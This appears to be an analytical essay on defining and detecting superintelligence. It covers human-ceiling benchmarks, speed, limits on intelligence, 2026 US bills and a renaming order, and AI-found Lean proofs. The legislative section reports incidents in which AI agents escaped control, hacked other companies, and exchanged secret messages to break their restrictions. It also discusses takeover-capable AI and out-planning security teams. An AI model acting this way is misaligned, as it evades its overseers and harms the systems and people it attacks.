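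"Possible human" is too vague to use in a definition of superintelligence without a rule about which enhancements count. Anti-doping rules in sport are a workable model. They allow altitude training but ban blood transfusions, although both help an athlete by increasing the number of red blood cells. The line is partly arbitrary, but athletes know where it is. A definition of superintelligence could similarly count only people with unedited genes and no implants, and "possible human" would then be no vaguer than most terms in a rulebook.

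### A person nobody can observe

Even with a precise rule about who counts as human, the best possible human would still be hypothetical. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* argues that a definition must come with a clear way to measure progress. On that view, the best-possible-human criterion fails because nobody can measure progress against a hypothetical person.

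A weaker standard would require only bounds on the human ceiling. Genewein and colleagues approach ASI itself this way. They estimate it from below by extrapolating from today's systems and bound it from above with AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest Legg-Hutter score. For the human ceiling, the lower bound would be the best that anyone has done, and the upper bound would be something that no human brain could do. A system below the lower bound would fail and one above the upper bound would pass, but nobody could tell whether a system between them had passed.

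An upper bound on human ability is easy to find for some tasks. If a person can take at most 100 serial steps a second, they can take at most 360,000 in an hour. A machine that completes a task requiring a million serial steps in an hour has therefore beaten every possible human at that task. But a calculator chip can do this too, so passing such a bound is not enough to show superintelligence.

Finding an upper bound for a task like inventing a new theory of physics is much harder, because nobody knows the fewest steps it could take. Aaronson stresses how hard it is to prove that a problem needs many steps. After decades of effort, mathematicians can't prove that P differs from NP, which roughly means that some puzzles are much harder to solve than to check. Expert opinion is not a safe substitute for proof. Most theorists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but Fortnow recounts that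 OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026.

The gap between the bounds can be wide, as it is in chess. Carlsen's rating of about 2,840 is a lower bound on what humans can achieve. The only firm upper bound is perfect play, and nobody knows what rating that would earn. Stockfish, at about 3,650, lies between them, so we can't tell from these bounds whether a person with ideal training could match it.

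The claim that no possible human could do something is easier to refute than to prove, because it is false as soon as one person does it. An examiner can therefore have talented people study a system's work, train them for a few years and see whether they catch up. If they do, the system was not above the human ceiling at that task. If they don't, the claim is more credible but still unproven, as are many respectable scientific claims, including the claim that nobody can build a perpetual-motion machine. So the criterion makes sense as a hypothesis, but nobody could use it to certify a superintelligence.

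### A human mind running 10,000 times faster

In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom also asked whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. The next day, Anders Sandberg (1997) replied that speed increases only "quantitative" intelligence, the number of problems a mind can solve in a given time, and leaves "qualitative" intelligence, the ability to find good solutions, unchanged. His example was a dog copied into a computer, which would remain a dog even if it lived for thousands of years.

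Suppose a computer runs an exact copy of an able engineer's brain at 10,000 times its normal speed. Nobody has yet copied a human brain, but this case separates speed from quality of thought better than any real system does. The copy experiences a year in about 53 minutes and takes about a million serial steps a second, far more than any brain made of nerve cells could. Yet the engineer could have had all the same thoughts with more time.

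Whether the copy is a superintelligence depends on the definition.

| Definition | Is the copy a superintelligence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Probably not | It is faster than the cleverest person, but not cleverer at every activity |
| *FAQ*, 1998 | Only a "weak" one | It has a human-like mind at a higher clock speed |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | Yes, a speed superintelligence | It does what a human mind can do, but much faster |
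| Chalmers, AI++ | No | He treats speed and intelligence as independent |
| Genewein and colleagues | Not on its own | In a year it does 10,000 person-years of work, and the experts' total is about 300,000 |
| *Clarifying and predicting AGI* | No | Eight billion people do eight billion person-years of work in a year |
| Best possible human, no deadline | No | A patient person could produce the same work |
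| Best possible human, with a deadline | Yes, if the deadline is tight enough at nearly every task | No brain made of nerve cells could finish in time |

Its Legg-Hutter score would equal the engineer's, because the environments in that framework do not change until the agent acts, however long it takes to choose an action.

If the copied brain in the last row still counts as human, it is a possible human, so it can't be more intelligent than the most intelligent possible human. Anyone who calls the copy superintelligent therefore has to claim that a human mind stops being human when it moves into a computer, even though its thoughts are the same.

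Whether the copy meets the definition used by Genewein and colleagues depends on the project. If experts need ten years because each step must wait for the one before, the copy could do the same thinking in less than nine hours. But if they need ten years because the project has thousands of separate tasks, a single copy would take thirty years. Thirty copies could do the 300,000 person-years of work in one year, provided they had all the skills of the people they replaced.

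Sandberg's comparison with a dog is slightly misleading, because people, unlike dogs, can invent writing and look for better methods, but often lack the time. Mathematicians needed about 2,300 years to get from Euclid to today's mathematics, and their brains didn't get any faster along the way. The copy would live through 2,300 years in about 12 weeks. One mind working alone, with a human memory that might fill up, wouldn't repeat the work of a whole civilisation, but it could discover many methods that the engineer would never have time to find.

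The copy exceeds the speed limit set by nerve signals without any new kind of thought, so a definition based on that limit alone would treat faster thinking as better thinking. The difference may not matter much to someone trying to stop the copy from doing harm. If a security team took an hour to respond to each of its moves, the copy would have the equivalent of more than a year to plan the next one.

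### Limits on intelligence itself

A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human still has to wait for the rest of the world, which runs at its usual speed. A laboratory test that takes a day would feel to it like 27 years. If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one of experiments, the mind would need a year and about eight hours to complete it, which is less than ten times faster.

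In the Technium essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that nobody can cure cancer or work out how cells age by thinking alone, because researchers don't yet have the data. He calls the neglect of this point "thinkism". He is right about much of biology, but the need for data limits what a superintelligence could achieve, not whether one could exist. It also matters less in mathematics and programming, where most of the work is thinking.

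Kelly's more radical suggestion is that intelligence may have a maximum and that people may already be near it. He reasons that since every physical quantity seems to be finite, intelligence probably is too. But a finite limit can be far above human ability. The speed of light, for example, is finite but 10 million times the speed that Legg gave for nerve signals. Machines have also passed the best people by large margins in chess, Go and protein structure prediction, so human ability was not the maximum in those areas. It would be a strange coincidence if people were near the limit in every area where machines have not yet overtaken them.

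He also thinks that intelligence has many dimensions, and that future AIs will exceed people in some of them but no single system will exceed people in all. If he is right, superintelligence as most people define it will never arrive, but the reason would be trade-offs in design rather than a maximum to intelligence. His evidence for such trade-offs is an engineering rule of thumb that a machine can't be the best at everything. However, a general machine only has to be better than people to count as a superintelligence, even if specialised machines are better than it at some tasks.

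Another argument is that a mind has only eight basic ways to deal with conflicting information and limited resources. Once it does all eight as well as possible, more computing power can make it faster and broader but can't give it a new kind of intelligence. On this view, "superintelligence" is the wrong word for ordinary intelligence with better equipment.

The list of eight basic operations may be wrong, but the more serious problem is that even if minds have only those eight, what they achieve depends on how they combine them. Engineers can build any digital circuit from copies of one part, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. A pocket calculator and a supercomputer can therefore share one basic operation and still differ enormously in what they can do.

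In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Reginald Raye relies on firmer results. Some apply to every possible mind. For instance, no general procedure can predict what every computer program will do, and in many cases the only way to find out is to run the program. Other results concern evidence. Forecasting a chaotic system such as the weather further ahead requires exponentially more precise measurements. If small errors double every two days, making the measurements 1,000 times more precise extends a forecast by only about 20 days, however intelligent the forecaster is. Raye still concludes that intelligence could go far beyond the human level, though not infinitely far.

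Diminishing returns could slow AI progress without setting a fixed limit on it. Genewein and colleagues point out that the simplest ways to approximate AIXI need computing power to grow very rapidly for each steady gain in intelligence. They estimate that effective computing power has been growing roughly tenfold a year. If each equal improvement took ten times as much of it as the last, AI would still improve by one such step a year while that growth continued. Progress would then depend on chips, electricity and money, and could stall at any level. They see no reason for it to stall at the human level in particular, and consider a plateau there unlikely, at least for groups of AIs working together.

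### Technological maturity instead of people

All these difficulties come from measuring superintelligence against people. One proposal instead defines superintelligence by technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the technology that the laws of physics allow. An AGI would be an AI that could keep advancing technology without human help and would eventually get at least as far as people could have. A superintelligence would be a mind that is already technologically mature.

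The proposal separates a mind's eventual reach from its progress so far, which Deutsch's argument tends to conflate. People, AGIs and superintelligences might all have the same eventual reach, because each could in principle keep making discoveries for ever, but they would differ in how far they had got. An AI that could do every human job would still count only as an AGI, because it might be centuries away from maturity.

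Like the standard of the best possible human, this anchor stays fixed when actual people change, but it doesn't require anyone to decide which enhanced brains count as human. It also avoids the problem of the accelerated engineer, because the copy would not be a superintelligence until it had made the necessary discoveries.

However, the technology a system has developed depends partly on how much time it has had. A brilliant new system would not qualify because it would not yet have run any experiments or built any factories, while a much less intelligent one might qualify if it inherited a complete library of mature technology. The definition could instead be based on how quickly a system would reach technological maturity from a fixed starting point, but that brings back the problem of choosing a deadline.

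Nobody knows where technological maturity lies, either. Genewein and colleagues list physical limits on any intelligence, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase information, but they add that we can't tell from these limits whether particular feats, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain, are possible. An examiner who can't say what the best possible human could do would find it even harder to describe the best possible technology.

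Technological maturity is also far too high a bar for decisions about safety. A system could be better than all of humanity at science, strategy and persuasion, and able to take control from people, while still thousands of discoveries short of maturity. Maturity is more useful as the upper end of the scale, where even a superintelligence would run out of things to invent.

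## Definitions of superintelligence in law and politics

Bostrom's definition has no legal force, but once lawmakers write a threshold into a statute, regulators and courts have to decide whether a real system meets it. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. Six days later, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence".

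### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill sets two tests for superintelligence and would ban any system that meets either one. The performance test compares AI with people across many tasks. The power test covers AI that could defeat humanity, regardless of its other abilities.

The performance test became slightly stricter within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from 3 September, covered AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill they introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Matching human performance is no longer enough, and "most" means more than half of domains or tasks, whereas "a broad range" could be a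 small share of them.

Even the stricter wording sets a threshold close to AGI, because the comparison group is just "human". If that means a typical adult, the bill's superintelligence barely differs from the AGI of Genewein and colleagues, which matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. A developer on trial would argue that "human" means the best human, and might succeed, because American courts resolve genuine ambiguity in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The threshold would then be much higher, but still below superhuman general AI, because a system could meet it while being worse than people at almost half of all tasks.

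"Domains or tasks" is also ambiguous. The system in the earlier example, which beat people in nine of ten domains but at only nine of 30 tasks, would be illegal if a court counted domains and legal if it counted tasks.

The performance test has no margin, and the summary puts no limit on the time, money or tools that either side may use. It also includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the required level. This stops a developer from avoiding the ban by adding a filter that anyone could remove, but it also makes a system's legal status depend on how other people could modify it. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did far better at the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games when testers changed only the software around it.

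OpenAI released Astra on the day the sponsors announced their bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the performance test in the bill's summary arguably covered a commercial product on the day the bill was announced.

Sanders gave a much stricter definition in a post that day, calling superintelligence "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate independently beyond human control. The post requires both conditions, while a system need only meet one of the bill's two tests. Someone could agree with the post and still oppose the bill, because a system could meet the bill's definition by slightly outperforming a typical adult at most office work, without being smarter than every human.

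### A threshold based on power

The power test in the introduced bill covers a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It has the same four parts as other thresholds, but in an unusual form. The task set contains only that one task, the comparison group is everyone who would resist, the margin is whatever is enough to win, and the conditions are the world's actual defences.

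This criterion does not require a scale of intelligence. It resembles the idea of "takeover-capable AI", a term some safety researchers prefer to "overwhelming superintelligence". It can also cover systems that the performance test misses. A program that was brilliant at designing viruses and planning how to release them might be able to destroy humanity even if it did worse than people at most other tasks.

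However, a system's legal status would change whenever the defences against it changed. For example, if an AI could take control only by exploiting a flaw in power-grid software, it would become legal once engineers fixed the flaw. A regulator would also have to decide whether many coordinated copies of an AI count as one system.

The September summary broadened the test to include disempowering humanity by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Undermining a government, unlike overthrowing one, is a matter of degree, and critics already accuse social media algorithms of it.

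The worst problem is that nobody can directly test whether an AI could overthrow humanity, as they could test its chess by having it play a grandmaster. Regulators would have to infer the ability from simulations and from simpler skills that a takeover would require.

### Precursor traits

The bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying AI that displays any one of six simpler abilities, even if it meets neither test. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the text, which calls each ability a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" and defines the term as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions, according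 to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Regulating precursors makes sense if superintelligence might arrive quickly. Good's intelligence explosion requires only the ability to design better machines, so a ban that applied only once a system had reached general superiority could come too late. Specific abilities are also easier to test, because examiners can measure how much a model helps a chemist without deciding how to weigh chemistry against other abilities.

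But the traits need minimum thresholds, because without them each trait covers harmless programs as well as dangerous ones. A poker program that bluffs is deceiving humans, and researchers built programs that could out-bluff professionals years ago. Ordinary software that tunes an AI system's settings automates a small part of AI research.

Reason's main criticism is that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement, when introducing the bill, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which the bill lists as traits. Reason also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company uses AI in its research. Reason concedes that it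 is debatable whether this "greatly" accelerates research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

Reason is probably right that the ban's plain wording would cover some current systems. A court could read "automate" to mean automating the whole process of AI research, which today's public models can't do. But a company facing criminal penalties would be unwise to rely on that reading, especially since the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

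A numerical threshold would help clarify which systems a law covers. If the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic is right, a ban on systems that can speed up AI progress 1.5 times would cover what the company uses now, but a ban set at three times would not. Legislators would still have to specify how to measure the pace, because METR's "twice as fast" and the AI Futures Project's 1.7 refer to different things.

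Another way to handle precursors is to restrict them without banning them, as drug laws sometimes do. American pharmacies can sell cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which is used to make methamphetamine, but must limit how much each customer buys and keep records. Lawmakers chose restrictions over a ban because pseudoephedrine has legitimate uses. Most of the bill's traits have legitimate uses too. For example, an AI that accelerates AI research could also help researchers find ways to control AI.

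Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Such a ban would not depend on comparing AI with humans. According to Reason, the existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it. A narrower law would need to define it, because AI already helps build its successors and the law would have to specify how much of the work people must still do.

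### Why the sponsors want a low bar

Sanders and Casar base their case on what current systems have done. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. In one incident, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the restrictions on them, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

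The sponsors also want to hold companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar say that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour these pledges. However, the companies promised to stop until they had adequate safeguards, so their pledges support a pause better than a permanent ban.

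The usual argument for a precautionary threshold is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let *p* be the chance that a system is catastrophically dangerous, *C* the cost of failing to ban it if it is, and *B* the cost of banning it if it is safe. A ban then has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *C*)

If a catastrophe is 999 times as bad as a mistaken ban, banning a system is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds one in 1,000. A legislator who accepts those figures would deliberately set the threshold low enough to ban many safe systems.

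This argument is weak because it compares a ban only with doing nothing. A temporary pause or compulsory testing might prevent most of the same harm with fewer drawbacks. The bill itself would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. The permanent ban makes a difference for systems that could otherwise have earned a charter.

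Some people who share the sponsors' worries want a less drastic response. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and says a temporary pause may be necessary, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban imposed by one country alone. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

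The incidents are good evidence that companies can't reliably contain their AI. They support rules about hacking, deception and containment more directly than they support a ban based on general performance, because the agents didn't need to outperform people at most tasks to cause trouble.

### A Senate bill, a public statement and a draft treaty

An earlier Senate proposal used a similar performance test for a much milder purpose. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems for testing before deployment or face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill for requiring the Department of Energy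 to evaluate whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and to recommend oversight.

Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of superintelligence requires an AI to meet three conditions. It must be able to work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Sanders and Casar require only the performance condition, in almost the same form, which lowers the threshold considerably. They also attached a prison sentence to their definition, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's earlier bill defines superintelligence mainly so that officials know what to look for.

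The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, set a much higher threshold in October 2025. Its statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories.

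"All humans" could mean every individual or everyone together, an ambiguity also present in Bostrom's definition. This does little harm in a statement, because people can support it without agreeing on exactly which systems it covers. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), which summarises Sanders's March 2026 bill to halt the construction of AI data centres, quotes the statement's call for a prohibition. His September bill sets a lower threshold and imposes a ban with no conditions for lifting it.

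One draft treaty defines superintelligence even more strictly, as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Taken literally, no AI could meet this definition, because people can already play simple games like noughts and crosses perfectly. The flaw hardly matters, because the definition is there to explain the treaty's purpose, and enforcement doesn't rely on anyone detecting a superintelligence. The treaty's main rule prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 operations, which can be measured.

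| Text | Comparison group | Tasks | Margin | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar summary, performance test | "Human" | A broad range | None, a tie counts | Permanent ban |
| Sanders–Casar bill, performance test | "Human" | Most | Any | Permanent ban |
| Sanders–Casar bill, power test | Everyone who would resist | Destroying or disempowering humanity | Enough to win | Permanent ban |
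| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "Human" | Most, plus autonomy and self-modification | None, a tie counts | Evaluation and proposals for oversight |
| Future of Life Institute statement | All humans | Essentially all | Significant | Proposed ban until it is safe and has public support |
| Draft treaty | Humans | All | Substantial | None directly, because limits on training apply first |

Both American bills also use training computation to decide which systems count as advanced. Sanders and Casar's limit is 10^25 operations, and Hawley and Blumenthal's is 10^26. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so it needed roughly

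6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This 2024 model therefore exceeds the limits in the treaty and in Sanders and Casar's bill, but not the limit in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. No one would call it a superintelligence. A computing limit works as a precautionary proxy, and a developer can check before training starts whether a model will exceed it.

The proxy becomes less accurate as methods improve, much as the export controls of the 1990s did. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^23 in four years, which is below all three limits. The treaty's drafters expected it to be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it.

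### "Super intelligence" as the official name for AI

Trump announced "super intelligence" as the new name for artificial intelligence at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, saying that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It requires agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in their communications, websites, reports and policy documents, but leaves existing laws unchanged, according to Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order also gives Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

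Under this usage, a system doesn't have to outperform anyone to be a super intelligence. The name applies to a whole technology, so it has no comparison group, task set, margin or conditions. Deep Blue would qualify, and so would a spam filter that makes more mistakes than its users.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) created a web page on artificial intelligence in 2017. The day after Trump signed the order, the page was titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), though it still links to the agency's "AI Risk Management Framework". In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found in December that some other agencies still used "AI", even though Trump had called people who don't use the new term "the enemy".

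Trump calls "super intelligence" a "much more accurate term" for AI. Current AI does surpass people at many tasks, so the word "super" has some basis. But the government already had a name for AI in general, and if "superintelligence" replaces it, people will need another word for a level far above human ability. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* raised this objection on the day of the announcement.

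The renaming doesn't directly affect Sanders and Casar's bill, which has its own definition of "artificial superintelligence". It could affect a future statute that used "super intelligence" without defining it. Since January 2021, federal law has defined AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A program that recommends films, for example, would legally be a super intelligence if Congress attached the new name to that definition.

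Diplomacy could suffer sooner. Sanders and Casar want the State Department to negotiate international agreements against superintelligence. Under Trump's order, American diplomats would have to explain that they wanted to ban one kind of super intelligence while their government promoted the rest.

Companies had already loosened the word's meaning. In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" that would help each user pursue their own goals. The phrase describes who will have the technology and what it is for, but not how far it must surpass human ability. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has used the word in a sense closer to its older one, warning that superintelligence is coming soon and urging leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI.

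## How to tell that a system has crossed the threshold

Most AI tests compare a system's answers with a key that human experts wrote. This works only while the experts know more than the system. Once a system overtakes them, it loses marks wherever it is right and they are wrong. Suppose the key to a set of yes-or-no questions is right 90% of the time. A system that always answers correctly scores 90%, while one that gives the same answers as the experts, including their mistakes, scores 100%.

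Go players now use programs such as KataGo to score professionals' moves. They trust KataGo's scores because it can beat the professionals, and anyone who knows the rules can see who won a game. To recognise a superintelligence, an examiner needs similar checks for other tasks, so that they can judge an answer without being able to produce it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the most reliable check. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author writes the theorem and every step of the argument as code. A small program called the kernel then tests each step against fixed rules of logic. This checking takes no mathematical talent, so it works equally well on a student's proof and a superintelligence's.

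On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line. This limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) notes that there was no paper, only Lean code.

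The Lean community certified the proof the next day, and its blog post *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check in which a second kernel went through almost 1.5 million declarations and found no errors.

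People had to use mathematical judgement only on the statement, which is a few lines long, and didn't have to follow the other 17 million lines.

Checking proofs without a machine is slow. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI solutions to ten problems in a test called First Proof, which Johnson describes in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*. Between them, four AI systems earned passing grades on seven of the ten problems. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in one day. At three mathematicians per problem, grading those would have taken more than 1,100 people. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech et al. consider normal in frontier mathematics.

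A certificate shows that a theorem is true, but not how hard it was to prove. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* gives the example of an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain. Measuring difficulty requires a record of how well other people did on the same problem.

### Problems that people failed to solve

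If a machine solves a problem that many able people tried to solve for decades, it has done something they could not, and evaluators don't need an answer key to establish that. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* provides a rough human baseline. Notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, so half of those open at any time were still open a century later. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about 0.35 of every 100 open conjectures in six months.

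djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in six months, during a wave of results by AI or by people who relied heavily on it. That is about 90 times the historical rate. It is also more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. AI Impacts warns that several biases distort its half-life, but they would have to be enormous to explain a gap of this size.

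The figures don't support the deflationary explanation that AI is mainly good at searching for counterexamples, where one lucky find settles the matter. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, they made up 78 of the 372.

Counts like these depend on which problems go on the list. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so 372 results is a success rate of about 9%. Someone who saw only the successes might greatly overestimate the model's reliability. djbinder's ranking avoids this bias because a problem's place on it doesn't depend on whether AI has solved it, but counting solved problems on it still gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as each of the other 99 problems. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls counts from existing lists a crude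 metric and says the value of AI's contributions to mathematics is hard to quantify.

A long record of failure is also weak evidence of a human limit if few people were trying. Few people were trying to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis before OpenAI's AI did. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a separate refutation with no human input. But neither refutation is as strong evidence about human limits as the Riemann proof, because generations of mathematicians wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis and many tried.

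On the other hand, AI did not produce the claimed proof alone. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises press coverage that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge has said that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The "human obsolescence" definition requires a superintelligence to do virtually as well alone as with human help, so months of useful guidance count against the system.

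Dividing the credit between humans and AI can be impossible. Epoch AI's *Open problems*, a benchmark of unsolved problems, counts a problem as solved by AI only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. Epoch AI withheld that label from one solution after an author said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning.

### Could a person have found these proofs?

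All these results go beyond what people had done. The claim that no possible human could have achieved them is stronger, and a short proof is evidence against it.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about operators on a Hilbert space, which are roughly matrices with infinitely many rows and columns. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on such a space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the one that contains only zero, into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the paper proves that the answer is no by building an operator that has no such subspace. People had failed to find this construction, but anyone who had thought of it could have written a proof of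 this length.

A person could read the Riemann proof in a little over five weeks of full-time work, at ten seconds a line, though its original length made it look like a better candidate for something beyond any human. The released proof had 17 million lines of Lean, which would take nearly 24 years to read at the same pace, and Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, 1/220 of the original length.

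People can read the 76,000 lines of Lean code without understanding the proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to 13 others in classical terms but doesn't prove any of them outright, as the Lean code does. People therefore don't yet have a complete proof that they can follow, but the shorter version shows that the length of the first was poor evidence about human limits. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis supports the same conclusion, since researchers posted simpler refutations within days.

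The AI proofs also use ideas that people already had. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric object called a manifold with one from another branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A person who knew every mathematician's favourite tricks might have found many of the same proofs, but nobody knows them all. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

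In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do new things. If he is right, humans can at least learn the ideas. We would expect this if finding the proofs took more ability than any actual human has, but no more than some possible human could have.

Pace is a better argument for a superhuman lead. Leech and his co-authors estimate that each October result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary use. To keep up, a person would have to settle an open problem every three hours for 47 days without sleep, and it is hard to believe that any possible human could do that. But a brain can take about a million serial steps in three hours, and nobody knows the fewest steps a mind would need to find one of these proofs. The claim is therefore very plausible but unproven.

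### Contests and forecasts

A referee can tell who won a contest even when the players are much stronger than the referee. *OpenAI翻车！* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed all the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games and used 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline on the 25 public ones. The software counts the actions, so no expert has to judge how good they were.

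Setting records is also a contest, in which the players take turns. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and its rank is the number of independent solutions of infinite order, in whole numbers or fractions, needed to generate the rest. Curves of high rank are very hard to find, but a computer can quickly confirm that a list of solutions is correct and independent. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reported in September 2026 that Claude had beaten the human record in days. According to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*, it found curves of rank at least 30 and 31, whereas the previous advance had taken people 18 years.

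By November the record rank was at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* explains that the searches relied on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. AI took this human method further than people had, which shows that it is better at finding curves but is only weak evidence that it is better at inventing methods. AI has also not settled whether ranks can grow without limit, which mathematicians want to know.

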